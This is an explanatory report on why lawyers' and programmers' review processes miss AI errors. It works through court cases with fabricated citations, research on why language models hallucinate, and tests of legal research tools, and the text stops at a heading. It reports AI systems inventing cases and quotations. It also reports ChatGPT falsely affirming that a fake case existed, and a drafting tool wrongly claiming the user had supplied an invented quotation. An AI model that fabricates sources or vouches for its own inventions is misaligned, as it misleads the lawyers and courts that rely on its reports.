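# Why professional review lets AI errors through: false citations in court filings and unchecked code in production

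## What it means to check AI output in a law firm and a software team

Lawyers and programmers both produce text that other people act on. A judge may decide a case based on a lawyer's brief (the written argument to the court), and a company may process its customers' payments with a programmer's code. Many in both trades now draft with large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that learn from huge amounts of text to generate new text. *Verify, Guide, Train* (Robinson, Dickens and Gershenfeld, 2026) cites an industry survey in which 79% of legal professionals used AI in 2025, up from 19% in 2023. The models sometimes hallucinate, which means they present as fact claims that are invented or that their sources don't support. To catch hallucinations, law firms and software teams now rely on checks they had in place long before the models arrived.

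### What a case citation tells a court

American courts decide new cases partly by following old ones, so a legal argument leans on citations to earlier decisions. A federal judge in Manhattan, Castel (2023), in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, penalised two lawyers for citing decisions that did not exist. A lawyer who wants to cite that ruling writes:

> *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, 678 F. Supp. 3d 443, 448 (S.D.N.Y. 2023)

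The case name gives the two sides, Roberto Mata and the airline he sued. The next part shows that the decision starts on page 443 of volume 678 of the Federal Supplement, third series, which collects decisions of the federal trial courts. The number 448 is the pincite, the page where the reader should find the relevant passage (here, that page has the lawyers' names). The parentheses contain the court, here the Southern District of New York, and the year.

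A judge or a judge's clerk uses the citation to find the decision, turns to the pincite and reads whether the passage supports the sentence in the brief. The court and the year determine how much weight the decision carries. A federal trial judge in New York must follow the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York. The judge may find a ruling of the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, persuasive, but has no duty to follow it. Any part of a citation can be false while the rest is true, so false citations come in five kinds that need different checks. All five can look perfect, because the format is easy to imitate whether or not the decision exists.

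### From draft to filing

The drafter, often a junior lawyer, researches the question and writes the brief. They should check each sentence of argument against the court decision it relies on, with the decision open on the screen.

The next step is the cite-check, in which someone compares every citation and quotation in the finished draft with its source. The checker looks at whether a case with that name appears at the cited location, whether the quoted words are on the cited page, whether the decision supports the point, and whether a later court has overruled it.

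The supervising lawyer then checks the draft against their knowledge of the law, the facts and the client's aims. A good supervisor will catch a weak argument or a claim that sounds wrong, but can do so without opening any of the cases. The signing lawyer comes last, certifies the filing to the court and answers for its contents. In practice, the signing lawyer may check the draft against little more than a sense of how reliable its author is. In a small firm, one or two people fill all these roles, and the cite-check is probably the easiest step to drop because the finished brief looks the same without it.

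### From code to production

A programmer writes a change, or directs a model to write it, and compares what the code does with what the task requires, usually by running it. Automated tests then run the changed code and compare its outputs with outputs that somebody specified in advance as correct. They catch errors only in behavior that somebody thought to test. If a model writes both the code and the tests, the same mistake about what the code should do can appear in both.

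The author then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared code. A second programmer reads the changed lines and compares them with his or her understanding of how the system should work. Some reviewers also run the code, but many only read it. Finally, in a staged release, the team sends the new version to a small share of production, the live system that customers use, and compares its error rates and speed with the old version's before sending it to everyone.

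Checking is easier in software because tests and staged releases automatically compare the code's behaviour with something outside the code, repeatedly and with little effort. In the traditional legal process, only the cite-check is comparable, and a person has to do it by hand. Code that calls a missing library usually fails the first time anyone runs it, but nothing visibly fails when a brief cites a case that doesn't exist.

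### Review, verification and escaped errors

Review means reading a draft or a code change for quality. Verification means testing a specific claim against something independent of the draft, such as the cited opinion or a running test. It is easy to review without verifying, as when a partner spends an hour improving a brief but doesn't check any of its claims against a source.

An error in a draft becomes an escaped error when it passes the last internal check and reaches a court, a client or a running system. Court records contain almost only escaped errors. If a firm's cite-checker removes ten invented cases a week, there is no public record of it, so sanctions opinions cannot be used to measure how often the checks succeed.

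When a false citation reaches a judge, people tend to say that the lawyer "failed to check", which can mean two different things. Sometimes nobody compared the citation with its source. At other times somebody did but missed the problem, perhaps because they found a real case with a similar name and stopped there. A rule that orders people to check addresses the first failure but does little for the second, where the lawyer needs a better method or more time.

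### Why language models invent sources

The most developed explanation is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a preprint largely by researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It traces the problem to how models learn and how developers grade them. The peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), extends the argument with new experiments.

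In pretraining, the opening stage, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so the model picks them up. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern at all. One might think that a model trained only on true statements would produce only true statements, but Kalai and colleagues prove otherwise. Their proof turns writing into a yes-or-no question: is this statement valid? Any model implicitly answers it, because one can look at whether the probability the model gives a statement lies above or below a threshold. Test it on an even mix of true statements and random false ones, and its mistakes on the test set a floor under its mistakes in writing:

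> error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the yes-or-no test − V/E − δ

V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones. It is small for birthdays, where each correct date has 364 wrong alternatives. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. For facts without any pattern, the bound implies that the model's hallucination rate should be at least about the fraction of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

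The once-only rule explains invented citations less well than invented birthdays. Kalai and colleagues point out that people mention a publication in many places, so the rule predicts few invented references, yet references have been a prominent source of hallucinations. They suggest this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Presumably the same is true of court opinions, and obscure rulings that hardly anyone cites also have the once-only problem.

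Later training should teach a model to admit that it does not know, but developers compare models by their scores on standard tests. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". (One of the nine, SWE-bench, scores software fixes by whether they pass tests.) If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses none, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than a blank. If a wrong answer instead loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than t sure of its answer. At t = 0.9, a mistake loses nine points. Legal filing looks much more like a test with that nine-point penalty, but developers have mostly graded their models on tests that don't penalize wrong answers.

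In an experiment in the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain whenever the two answers disagreed. GPT-5's share of right answers fell from 49% to 42%, while its share of wrong answers, calculated from the published scores, fell from about 44% to about 14%. Most lawyers would accept that trade, but ordinary grading counts only right answers, so a leaderboard that uses it ranks the cautious version lower.

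*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) found the same behavior on a legal task. Models read a passage that cited a case and had to pick the holding (the point a court decided) that the case was cited for. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the right holding with a wrong one and offered "none of these" as an option. Six text-generating models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. Most of the six were small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

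Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. It also cites evidence that human raters, whose judgments steer later training, prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucination is not inevitable because a model can abstain. The disagreement seems to depend largely on whether declining to answer counts as a failure, and a lawyer does not need to settle it to file a brief. Hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, according to Kalai and colleagues, but a lawyer cannot use a lower rate to identify which citation is false.

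### Mata v. Avianca

In the first well-known court case, Roberto Mata sued Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit as filed too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed legal authority to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service, Fastcase, gave him limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine. He asked it to argue the point, then to provide supporting cases, then to show him more. ChatGPT generated excerpts from decisions that did not exist.

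Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than twenty-five years, signed the document and filed it on March 1, 2023. Castel found in *Mata v. Avianca* that LoDuca had read none of the cases cited in it. LoDuca had reviewed the document without verifying it. "I was basically looking for a flow," he testified, along with any large grammatical errors.

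Opposing counsel, representing Avianca, checked the citations and told the court on March 15 that they could not find most of the cases. They listed seven by name. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. The judge ran his own search, could not find several of the cases either, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce copies.

LoDuca asked for more time, falsely saying that he was on vacation when it was Schwartz who was away. On April 25, LoDuca swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with ChatGPT's excerpts attached. One of the invented cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named three real judges and had the citation 925 F.3d 1339, which belongs to *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of another court. The text starts as a claim over a death and turns into a complaint about an overbooked flight, so reading even the opening passages would have shown that the case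 was fake. Neither lawyer admitted to the court where the cases had come from until May 25, after the judge had ordered LoDuca to show why he should not face sanctions.

LoDuca did not check the cases. Schwartz is harder to classify. He had confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases on Fastcase. He had also looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it and kept quiet, though it is unclear from his testimony whether he looked before the March filing or only before the April affidavit. His check worked, but he explained the result away by supposing that the case might be unpublished or difficult to access. At some point (his accounts conflict) he also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case existed and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the leading legal databases. ChatGPT had supplied the case itself, so its answer was not an independent check, even though asking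 the model feels like checking.

On June 22, 2023, Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm jointly, and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge named as the author of a fake opinion. He added that the record would have looked quite different if they had told the truth soon after March 15. The lawyers' own defence counsel listed three of the fake cases in the table of authorities of a brief about them, then noticed the error and corrected it. Castel had called the circumstances unprecedented. Demir notes that by October 2026, one public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations.

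### The duties that already applied

The judge could apply an existing rule, because Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already covered false citations from AI. Under the rule, anyone who signs or files a court paper certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. The certification also covers later arguments based on the paper, so lawyers who stand by a citation after learning that it is false can break the rule again. Their firm shares responsibility for violations unless the circumstances are exceptional.

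Rule 11 does not specify what a reasonable inquiry involves. Castel treated making no inquiry as bad faith, whereas an inadequate inquiry might be only unreasonable. This mattered because a judge who raises sanctions on his own initiative, as Castel did, must find bad faith. He did not rule out relying on others. The two lawyers cited an earlier case in which an associate escaped sanctions after innocently relying on a client's sworn statement and the firm's files. But that associate had no reason for suspicion, while LoDuca knew that Schwartz was working outside his field.

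Professional conduct rules add further duties. New York's Rule 3.3 forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of law to a court or leaving their own earlier false statements uncorrected. Rules 5.1 and 5.3 of the American Bar Association (ABA) model rules, which most states adapt, require partners and supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the lawyers and staff under them comply.

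The ABA applied these rules to language models in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, a year after *Mata*. UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* lists candor toward courts and supervision among its main themes, along with competence, confidentiality, communication with clients and fees. The opinion, as Robinson and colleagues quote it, requires lawyers to review a model's output, including its citations, before filing it. The opinion is not binding by itself. JD Supra's *ABA Weighs in on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* describes such opinions as persuasive, and state bars and courts may take another view.

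Software has no general equivalent of a lawyer's signature, which certifies a filing to the court. A programmer's approval of a pull request can mean that they ran the code, read it or trust its author, depending on the team.

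## Kinds of false citation and the check each needs

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) draws on real court filings to classify false citations into five kinds: non-existent citations, case name mismatches, incorrect pincites, verbatim misquotes and content misrepresentations. One citation can be false in several of these ways. The kinds differ mostly in how far into the source a checker has to look to find the error.

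### Errors that a database lookup catches

A non-existent citation matches no real case. In *Sims v. Souily-Lefave* (2025), a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist, to a federal court in Nevada. The easiest way to catch this is to look up the citation in a legal database. Even a careful rereading of the brief won't reveal it.

A failed search is weaker evidence that a case is fake than a successful search is that the case exists. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. About 10% of them returned nothing on CourtListener, a free archive of court opinions. Most of the missing ones used numbers that Westlaw or LexisNexis assign in their own databases. So a checker who finds nothing should try a second database and keep the case out of the brief until somebody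 produces a copy. Schwartz should have done the same in *Mata* when he couldn't find *Varghese*.

A case name mismatch joins the name of one real case to the location of another. In *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive* (2025), the plaintiff's lawyer cited a Pennsylvania decision, *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.*, at 2019 WL 1396975. That Westlaw number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, from a federal court in New York. The same lookup catches this error if the checker compares the name, court and year on the screen with those in the brief. A checker who only wants to see that the search returns something will miss it. (*Varghese* was a close relative, an invented name with a real case's location.)

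### Errors that appear only on the cited page

An incorrect pincite gives the wrong page of the right case. Liu and colleagues' court example is really a missing pincite. In *SASC v. School Supply Connection* (2024), a federal court in Ohio warned a lawyer that it would disregard case citations without page numbers. The pre-ChatGPT briefs they studied contain better examples, such as a citation to page 67 of a Supreme Court decision instead of page 68.

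To catch a wrong pincite, the checker has to open the decision to the cited page, because a lookup confirms only where the decision starts. Free copies often lack the official page numbers, so this check may require a paid subscription. An error of one page is usually harmless, but a passage that isn't on the cited page may not be in the decision at all.

A verbatim misquote puts words in quotation marks that the cited decision doesn't contain. In *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive* (2025), a plaintiff cited the Supreme Court decision *Chambers v. NASCO* for courts' "inherent power to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct", but the quotation is not in the decision. *Chambers* is a leading case on courts' power to punish bad faith, so a lawyer who knew it well might have found the quotation plausible.

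The quickest way to check a quotation is to search the text of the decision for a distinctive phrase from it, which takes seconds. Brackets, ellipses and bad scans can make the search fail, and then someone has to compare the words by eye. Human lawyers misquote too. One of the pre-ChatGPT briefs had "so theoretical and broad" where the Supreme Court had written "so abstract and sweeping".

### Errors that only reading catches

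Content misrepresentation means citing a real case for something it does not support. In *Jakes v. Youngblood* (2025), the defendant's lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a Pennsylvania decision, for the rule that someone suing for defamation must show the exact defamatory words and their source. *Blackwell* contains nothing on that subject. To catch this kind of error, someone has to read the cited passage and enough of the surrounding decision to know what the court decided.

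A database lookup is an existence check. It can prove that a case exists, but determining whether the case supports the point takes a support check. Lawyers who sincerely say they "checked the citations" may have made only an existence check.

The taxonomy has no category for a real, accurately described case that a later court has overruled. A lawyer could correctly quote *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) as holding that states may not place an undue burden on abortion, but the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Lawyers can check for this with a citator, a service that lists how later courts have treated a decision. Westlaw and LexisNexis sell citators, while CourtListener has no information on whether a case is still good law. A lawyer still has to check what a citator's warning flag refers to, because a court may overrule a decision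 on one point and leave the rest standing.

Overruled cases turn up in filings with suspected AI errors. Damien Charlotin, who keeps a public database of court decisions on AI hallucinations, has a separate label for them. He applied that label to two appellate decisions in January 2026, *Tolbert v. State* in Georgia and *Riverchase v. Goldwyn* in Kansas.

### A dissent cited as law

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that a legal citation fails whenever the authority does not license the claim, which they call a failure of legal warrant. They require the source to exist, support the claim, apply in the relevant jurisdiction and circumstances, be current, and have the legal status the writer gives it.

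Their main example is a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. The deadline is 60 days, because Rule 4(a)(1)(B) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure applies when a federal agency is a party. An answer of 30 days that cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) would have a real source on the right topic, since that rule sets a 30-day deadline, but it would be wrong for this person.

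A dissent is a good test of whether their definition adds anything. Suppose a brief claims that the Constitution lets each state decide whether to allow same-sex marriage, and it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, 576 U.S. 644 (2015), quoting a passage from Chief Justice Roberts's dissent. The case exists, the name matches, the quotation and page number are accurate, and *Obergefell* is still good law. The passage agrees with the brief, but the majority held the opposite.

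This counts as content misrepresentation under the Princeton taxonomy, since the case does not support the claim. Yet a checker who only compares the brief's sentence with the cited page will pass it. The checker also has to ask whose words these are. If the lawyer adds "(Roberts, C.J., dissenting)" and presents the passage as an argument for changing the law, the citation becomes accurate without any change to the quotation. The status of a passage should therefore be checked separately, as careful cite-checkers have always done.

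So far there is little evidence that the broader framework improves on existing tests of AI systems. In a pilot, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three answers to each of six legal questions themselves and labelled the 42 claim-authority pairs in them. The pilot shows that the labels can separate a real source from a warranted claim, but not how often AI systems cite real sources for unwarranted claims. Taranukhin and Shwartz concede that their proposal would be less urgent if the extra labels rarely changed how systems rank.

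### One citation through every check

The illustration below uses an invented case, quotation and reporter series ("F.9th"). The times are rough guesses for a practised checker with a paid database.

> A carrier that accepts cargo without inspecting it "assumes the risk of any defect that inspection would have revealed." *Harlow v. Pike Freight Co.*, 212 F.9th 640, 647 (6th Cir. 2019).

| Question | What the checker does | What the checker finds | Time |
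|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Enters 212 F.9th 640 in a database | A decision starts on that page | 30 seconds |
| Is it the named case? | Compares the name, court and year | All three match | 10 seconds |
| Is the page right? | Opens page 647 | The passage is on page 649 | 1 minute |
| Is the quotation exact? | Compares it word for word | The opinion has "may assume", not "assumes" | 1 minute |
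| Does the case support the point? | Reads the passage and the court's conclusion | The sentence describes Harlow's argument, which the court rejected | 15 minutes |
| Is it still good law? | Runs a citator and reads any criticism | No later court has overruled it | 3 minutes |

The two lookup questions take 40 seconds and find nothing wrong. The fatal error appears only in the fifth row, which takes most of the roughly 20 minutes needed for all the checks. The briefs that Liu and colleagues collected averaged roughly 87 citations each. At these speeds, the lookups for such a brief would take about an hour and the full set of checks about 30 hours. The 30-hour figure is probably too high, since many citations have no quotation and lawyers already know some of the cases. Still, people on a deadline are likely to drop the slower checks.

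### The Dove Cay filing

A ten-lawyer firm did roughly this in the summer of 2025. It represented Dove Cay in *Pennantia v. Rose Cay Maritime*, a shipping dispute in the federal court in Manhattan, and had little time to oppose an emergency request. *Reminder*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reprints the firm's explanation to the judge.

On July 28, the lead lawyer used an AI program to write an outline that included cases and quotations from them. The lawyer looked up the cases on LexisNexis, confirmed that they were real and relevant to maritime liens, and left for a planned vacation on August 2. By August 4, the document had gone through more than eleven rounds of revision, but nobody had checked the quotations against the opinions, and two of the quotations were fictitious.

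This account comes from the firm's own filing opposing sanctions, but the judge accepted it. The case is hard because the lead lawyer did more than look the cases up. The cases existed and were on topic, and the firm said the other authorities cited in the document supported the same point. A supervising lawyer who knew maritime law could have read the invented quotations without noticing anything odd. Searching the two opinions for the quoted words would have shown in a minute or two that they were invented.

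The firm told Judge Sidney Stein that its lawyers must now verify every citation and quotation against an official source and certify before filing that they have done so. On September 26, Stein decided to take no further action.

### Research tools from legal publishers

Lawyers might hope to avoid these problems by using AI tools from legal database companies. These tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches the database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. The model can then draw on the text of a decision. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from its tool, Lexis+ AI.

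Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested that tool and two from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. They publicly registered their 202 legal questions before the test so that they could not pick questions afterwards to make the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam courses. Another 70 dealt with differences between courts or changes in the law, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

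The researchers ran the questions between March and May 2024 and scored the answers by hand. Another grader scored 48 of the answers without seeing the original scores and agreed with 85% of them.

LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of test questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, and GPT-4, working without a legal database, on 43%. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support it. A correct answer without a source counted as incomplete.

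The third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, had a hallucination rate close to that of Lexis+ AI, but this makes it look more reliable than it was. It gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, and about half of its other answers contained a hallucination.

These are rates per answer, so the 33% does not mean that a third of Westlaw's citations were false. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more chances to contain an error. The tools were most accurate on questions with false premises, so trick questions don't explain the results.

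Many of the errors that Magesh and colleagues describe would pass an existence check. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court held there. It also attributed a defendant's argument that a statute was unconstitutional to the federal appeals court that had rejected it. Lexis+ AI applied the *Casey* test two years after *Dobbs* and linked to a real and valid decision that described *Casey*. LexisNexis's promise about linked citations covered only whether the linked documents were real, so the company could keep it while its tool hallucinated on a sixth of the questions.

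The percentages describe products from early 2024, and lawyers should not apply them to current ones. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study covers neither Lexis Protégé nor the version of CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters launched in August 2025. Both companies disputed the findings, and Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed a lower rate. Demir's 2026 test used general-purpose models, so it gives no rate for any legal product.

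### When the vendor's tool is named in court

A newer product produced the same kinds of error in at least one case. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, examined two briefs from Steven Howe, the court-appointed lawyer for a man challenging his sentence. Howe had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel to create a first draft of the main brief, then worked on the draft for six hours. He repeated the process for the reply brief. The judges grew suspicious when they saw the file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results".

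Three quotations were false, although all the authorities in question were real. The judges searched for similar wording elsewhere and found none, so a mix-up between sources seemed unlikely. One of the three was attributed to the commentary to the federal Sentencing Guidelines, so the quotation check has to cover more than cases.

The main brief also claimed that the Sixth Circuit had reversed a longer sentence in *United States v. Washington*, when it had upheld it. Howe admitted that he had not adequately verified the draft. The court held that citing real authorities did not excuse him. It removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred the matter for possible discipline.

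In *Gharavi v. Google*, decided in January 2026, a declaration cited a Wisconsin criminal decision that did not exist. Charlotin's entry lists the tool as Bloomberg Law, another legal research service, but does not specify which feature. The federal court in Northern California attributed the mistake to reliance on Bloomberg and denied sanctions because the conduct was neither reckless nor in bad faith.

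## How false citations passed review inside law firms

Steven Howe wrote the *Farris* briefs with one staff member and a drafting tool. At larger firms, more people handle a draft before it is filed, and many of these firms have written rules on AI, yet their filings have contained the same kinds of error. When a judge demands an explanation, the firm's answer often shows which step failed to catch the error. The lawyers who write these answers are trying to avoid punishment, so details confirmed by emails, chat logs or a judge's own search deserve more trust than the rest.

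### The emergency motion in Prince Global Holdings

Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a law firm with offices in thirteen cities, wrote the federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan a letter with one of the most detailed lists of such errors. On April 9, 2026, the firm had filed an emergency motion in *In re Prince Global Holdings*, asking the court to protect the assets of a group of companies in the British Virgin Islands. The firm represented the joint provisional liquidators, who were temporarily in charge of the group.

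A week later, lawyers at another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, pointed out false citations in the motion. The partner responsible, Andrew Dietderich, learned of the problem on Thursday evening and wrote to Chief Judge Martin Glenn on Saturday. He admitted that some of the errors were AI hallucinations and attached Schedule A, a table of corrections.

The firm's lawyers cannot use generative AI until they complete two training modules, and the firm tracks who has finished them. In training, they learn to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual requires them to independently check every answer and citation they get from an AI program. According to Dietderich, the people who prepared the motion did not follow this policy.

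The firm's second safeguard was its general rules for reviewing citations, which apply whether or not anyone used AI. Dietderich's letter implies that this review took place, but the review missed the AI's errors and others that seem to come wholly or partly from manual mistakes.

The reviewers missed ordinary slips as well as the AI's errors, so the review was probably weak regardless of who or what had written the draft, and the unusual plausibility of machine-written text probably does not fully explain the failure. Dietderich did not describe what the reviewers did. They may have skimmed the citations for correct format, or they may have opened every case and read too fast. These failures need different remedies, and the letter does not show which one occurred.

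### What Schedule A corrected

Schedule A has 42 entries, 21 for the emergency motion and 21 for other filings in the case. Each entry covers one paragraph or footnote and may correct several errors. The table below roughly sorts the motion's errors. Some entries count in more than one row, and seven fit in none.

| Error in the motion | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong page of a source | 9 | The motion cited pages 6 and 7 of *BYJU's Alpha* for points on page 10 |
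| Quotation removed or replaced | 4 | Different words from *Team Systems* took the place of those in the motion |
| Wrong location for a whole decision | 3 | The motion put *Soundview Elite* at 503 B.R. 571 (2014) instead of 543 B.R. 78 (2016) |
| Copying slip in a quotation | 2 | The motion changed capital letters in *Innua Canada* |
| Inaccurate account of a ruling | 1 | The motion had *Three Arrows* "granting discovery", where the court had approved the way a subpoena was delivered |

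Of these kinds of error, a database lookup would catch only the wrong locations. A checker can find the others by opening the source, and can spot most of them with a glance at the cited page.

The errors in the replaced quotations would have been hard to notice without the source. The motion quoted the *Team Systems* court as finding that the defendants' conduct had "obscured the disposition of estate assets". In the corrected version, the court found "cause for concern" that a party might move or conceal assets. Both versions are about hidden assets, so a bankruptcy lawyer who remembered the case could have read the first without suspicion. The motion also quoted section 1519(b) of the Bankruptcy Code as allowing relief "on an ex parte basis", meaning without first hearing the other side. The correction deletes that clause.

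Sullivan & Cromwell attributed none of the 21 entries for other filings to AI. Many are trivial, such as a wrong paragraph number. One declaration confused a section of the Bankruptcy Code with a bankruptcy rule and gave the wrong subtitles for real reports by the UN human rights office and Amnesty International. A language model could easily make such subtitle errors, and Dietderich did not explain how the firm had ruled AI out, so the division between AI and human errors depends on the firm's own account.

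### Relying on someone else's cite-check

A cite-check also failed in a Delaware dispute over whether a company had to pay certain people's legal bills while their case was still going on. According to the judge's July 1 order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), Richard Rollo, a partner at Richards, Layton & Finger, signed a brief for the plaintiffs on January 22. Five days later, the defendants told the court that the brief contained invented quotations and legal claims.

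Rollo made this mistake even though he chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and had led internal training, according to Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026). He was also trying out an AI tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He used it to draft and condense arguments, gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the citations himself. In his first letter to the court after the defendants exposed the errors, he attributed the failure to the paralegal's review.

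Will ordered him to explain what instructions the paralegal had received, which databases the checkers had used and whether any lawyer had verified the text. She also asked whether the paralegal's edits had made it into the final brief. A cite-checker can find every error and still accomplish nothing if nobody transfers the corrections to the version the firm files, and this failure is easy to overlook.

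At Sethi Law Group, an immigration firm in California, no licensed lawyer checked the citations. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described the firm's process in *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), an order disciplining two of the firm's lawyers, Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds. A lawyer wrote the statement of facts for each brief. Law graduates who were not yet licensed then wrote the legal arguments, found the supporting cases and were supposed to check their own citations. Sethi and Rounds reviewed the result but told the court that they did "not normally vet" the graduates' citations.

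One of the briefs, for a family seeking asylum, cited two decisions that do not exist, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". It also attributed quotations to two real decisions that do not contain them. The government's lawyers did not mention any of this in their answer. Rounds found the two invented cases, but only while preparing to argue the appeal. The firm had banned AI, and the two lawyers said this was why they had not suspected it. They eventually conceded that the graduates had probably used it anyway.

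Both courts held the signing lawyer responsible, but they disagree about how much of the checking that lawyer may delegate. The Ninth Circuit requires whoever submits a filing to read the authorities in it. It quoted a California decision, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, under which no filing should cite anything the responsible lawyer "has not personally read and verified". According to Legal 500, the Delaware court accepts that senior lawyers routinely and properly rely on junior colleagues and paralegals for cite-checks. But a signing lawyer who knows that a draft contains AI-generated text must make sure somebody has read the authorities and that they support the argument.

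The Ninth Circuit's rule is clearer, and following it would have prevented the errors in both cases. It is also expensive, because a senior lawyer has to repeat much of the reading even after a competent junior has done it. Partners who cannot bill for that time will be tempted to sign without doing the reading.

Even the *Lnu* order contains mistakes. It gives the Westlaw tool the hallucination rate that Magesh and colleagues published for the Lexis tool, and vice versa. It also cites *Noland* to volume 336 of the California reports in one place and to volume 114 everywhere else. Neither mistake affects the outcome, but three judges issued the order as a warning about accuracy, so it shows how citation errors survive even when the people responsible have good reason to look for them.

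### Two approvals at Pinsent Masons

The best record of how reviewers came to approve a false citation comes from an English case, *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*. The judge, Mullen (2026), had the emails and internal messages of the lawyers involved, along with 59 pages of one lawyer's conversations with an AI program.

An insolvency practitioner, who manages the affairs of failed companies, was moving to a new firm. The law firm Pinsent Masons made an administrative application to the High Court in London to transfer his cases to a replacement and release him from liability for his past work. On March 20, 2026, the judge, Mullen, asked what power he had to release a liquidator.

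A junior solicitor, called Lawyer A in the judgment, put the question to an AI program the firm was piloting. The program produced a passage, presented as Rule 12.37(5) of the Insolvency Rules, that expressly gave courts this power. The real Rule 12.37(5) deals with who may apply for a transfer and does not mention release. The answer ended with advice to check the wording on the government's legislation website before relying on it.

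Lawyer A emailed the passage to Samantha Poulton, a senior associate, without mentioning AI or including the advice to check it. Poulton had once looked for such a power and found none, but she assumed that Lawyer A had found something she had missed.

On March 30, Lawyer A sent a draft letter to Poulton and to Steven Cottee, the supervising partner. Cottee relied on Lawyer A for the quotation and replied that the letter looked "good to go". Poulton then gave it only a cursory review because Cottee had already approved it. Both experienced lawyers approved the letter without opening the rule, which anyone can read online for free.

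Lawyer A seems to have had doubts as well. Seventeen minutes after Poulton's approval, Lawyer A asked the program again for the exact words of the rule. It repeated the invented text and recommended checking it, then tried to look up the rule and failed. When Lawyer A asked where the quotation came from, it wrongly answered that Lawyer A had supplied it. Lawyer A decided that the passage must be a paraphrase, removed the quotation marks but kept the introductory words "which provides as follows", and sent the letter to the court at 2.51pm.

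Asking a program to confirm its own quotation repeats Schwartz's mistake in *Mata*, where he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. In this case, the program gave repeated warnings that it could not confirm the text, but the supervisors never saw them and the only person who did ignored them.

The program could check the quotation once it had the source. On April 14, after the judge had challenged the quotation, Lawyer A pasted the full text of Rule 12.37 into it. The program then correctly reported that the quoted words did not appear in the rule.

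Mullen caught the error because he knew that part of the rules and the supposed power surprised him. He looked up the rule, then searched the rest of the rules for its key phrases. Applications like this one have no opposing side, so nobody else was there to find the mistake if he had trusted the letter. He made no final findings against the three lawyers, partly because Lawyer A had given no evidence. Still, the messages were written at the time of the events, so they are better evidence of how review works than most of what American firms have told their courts.

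### A tool mistaken for a checker

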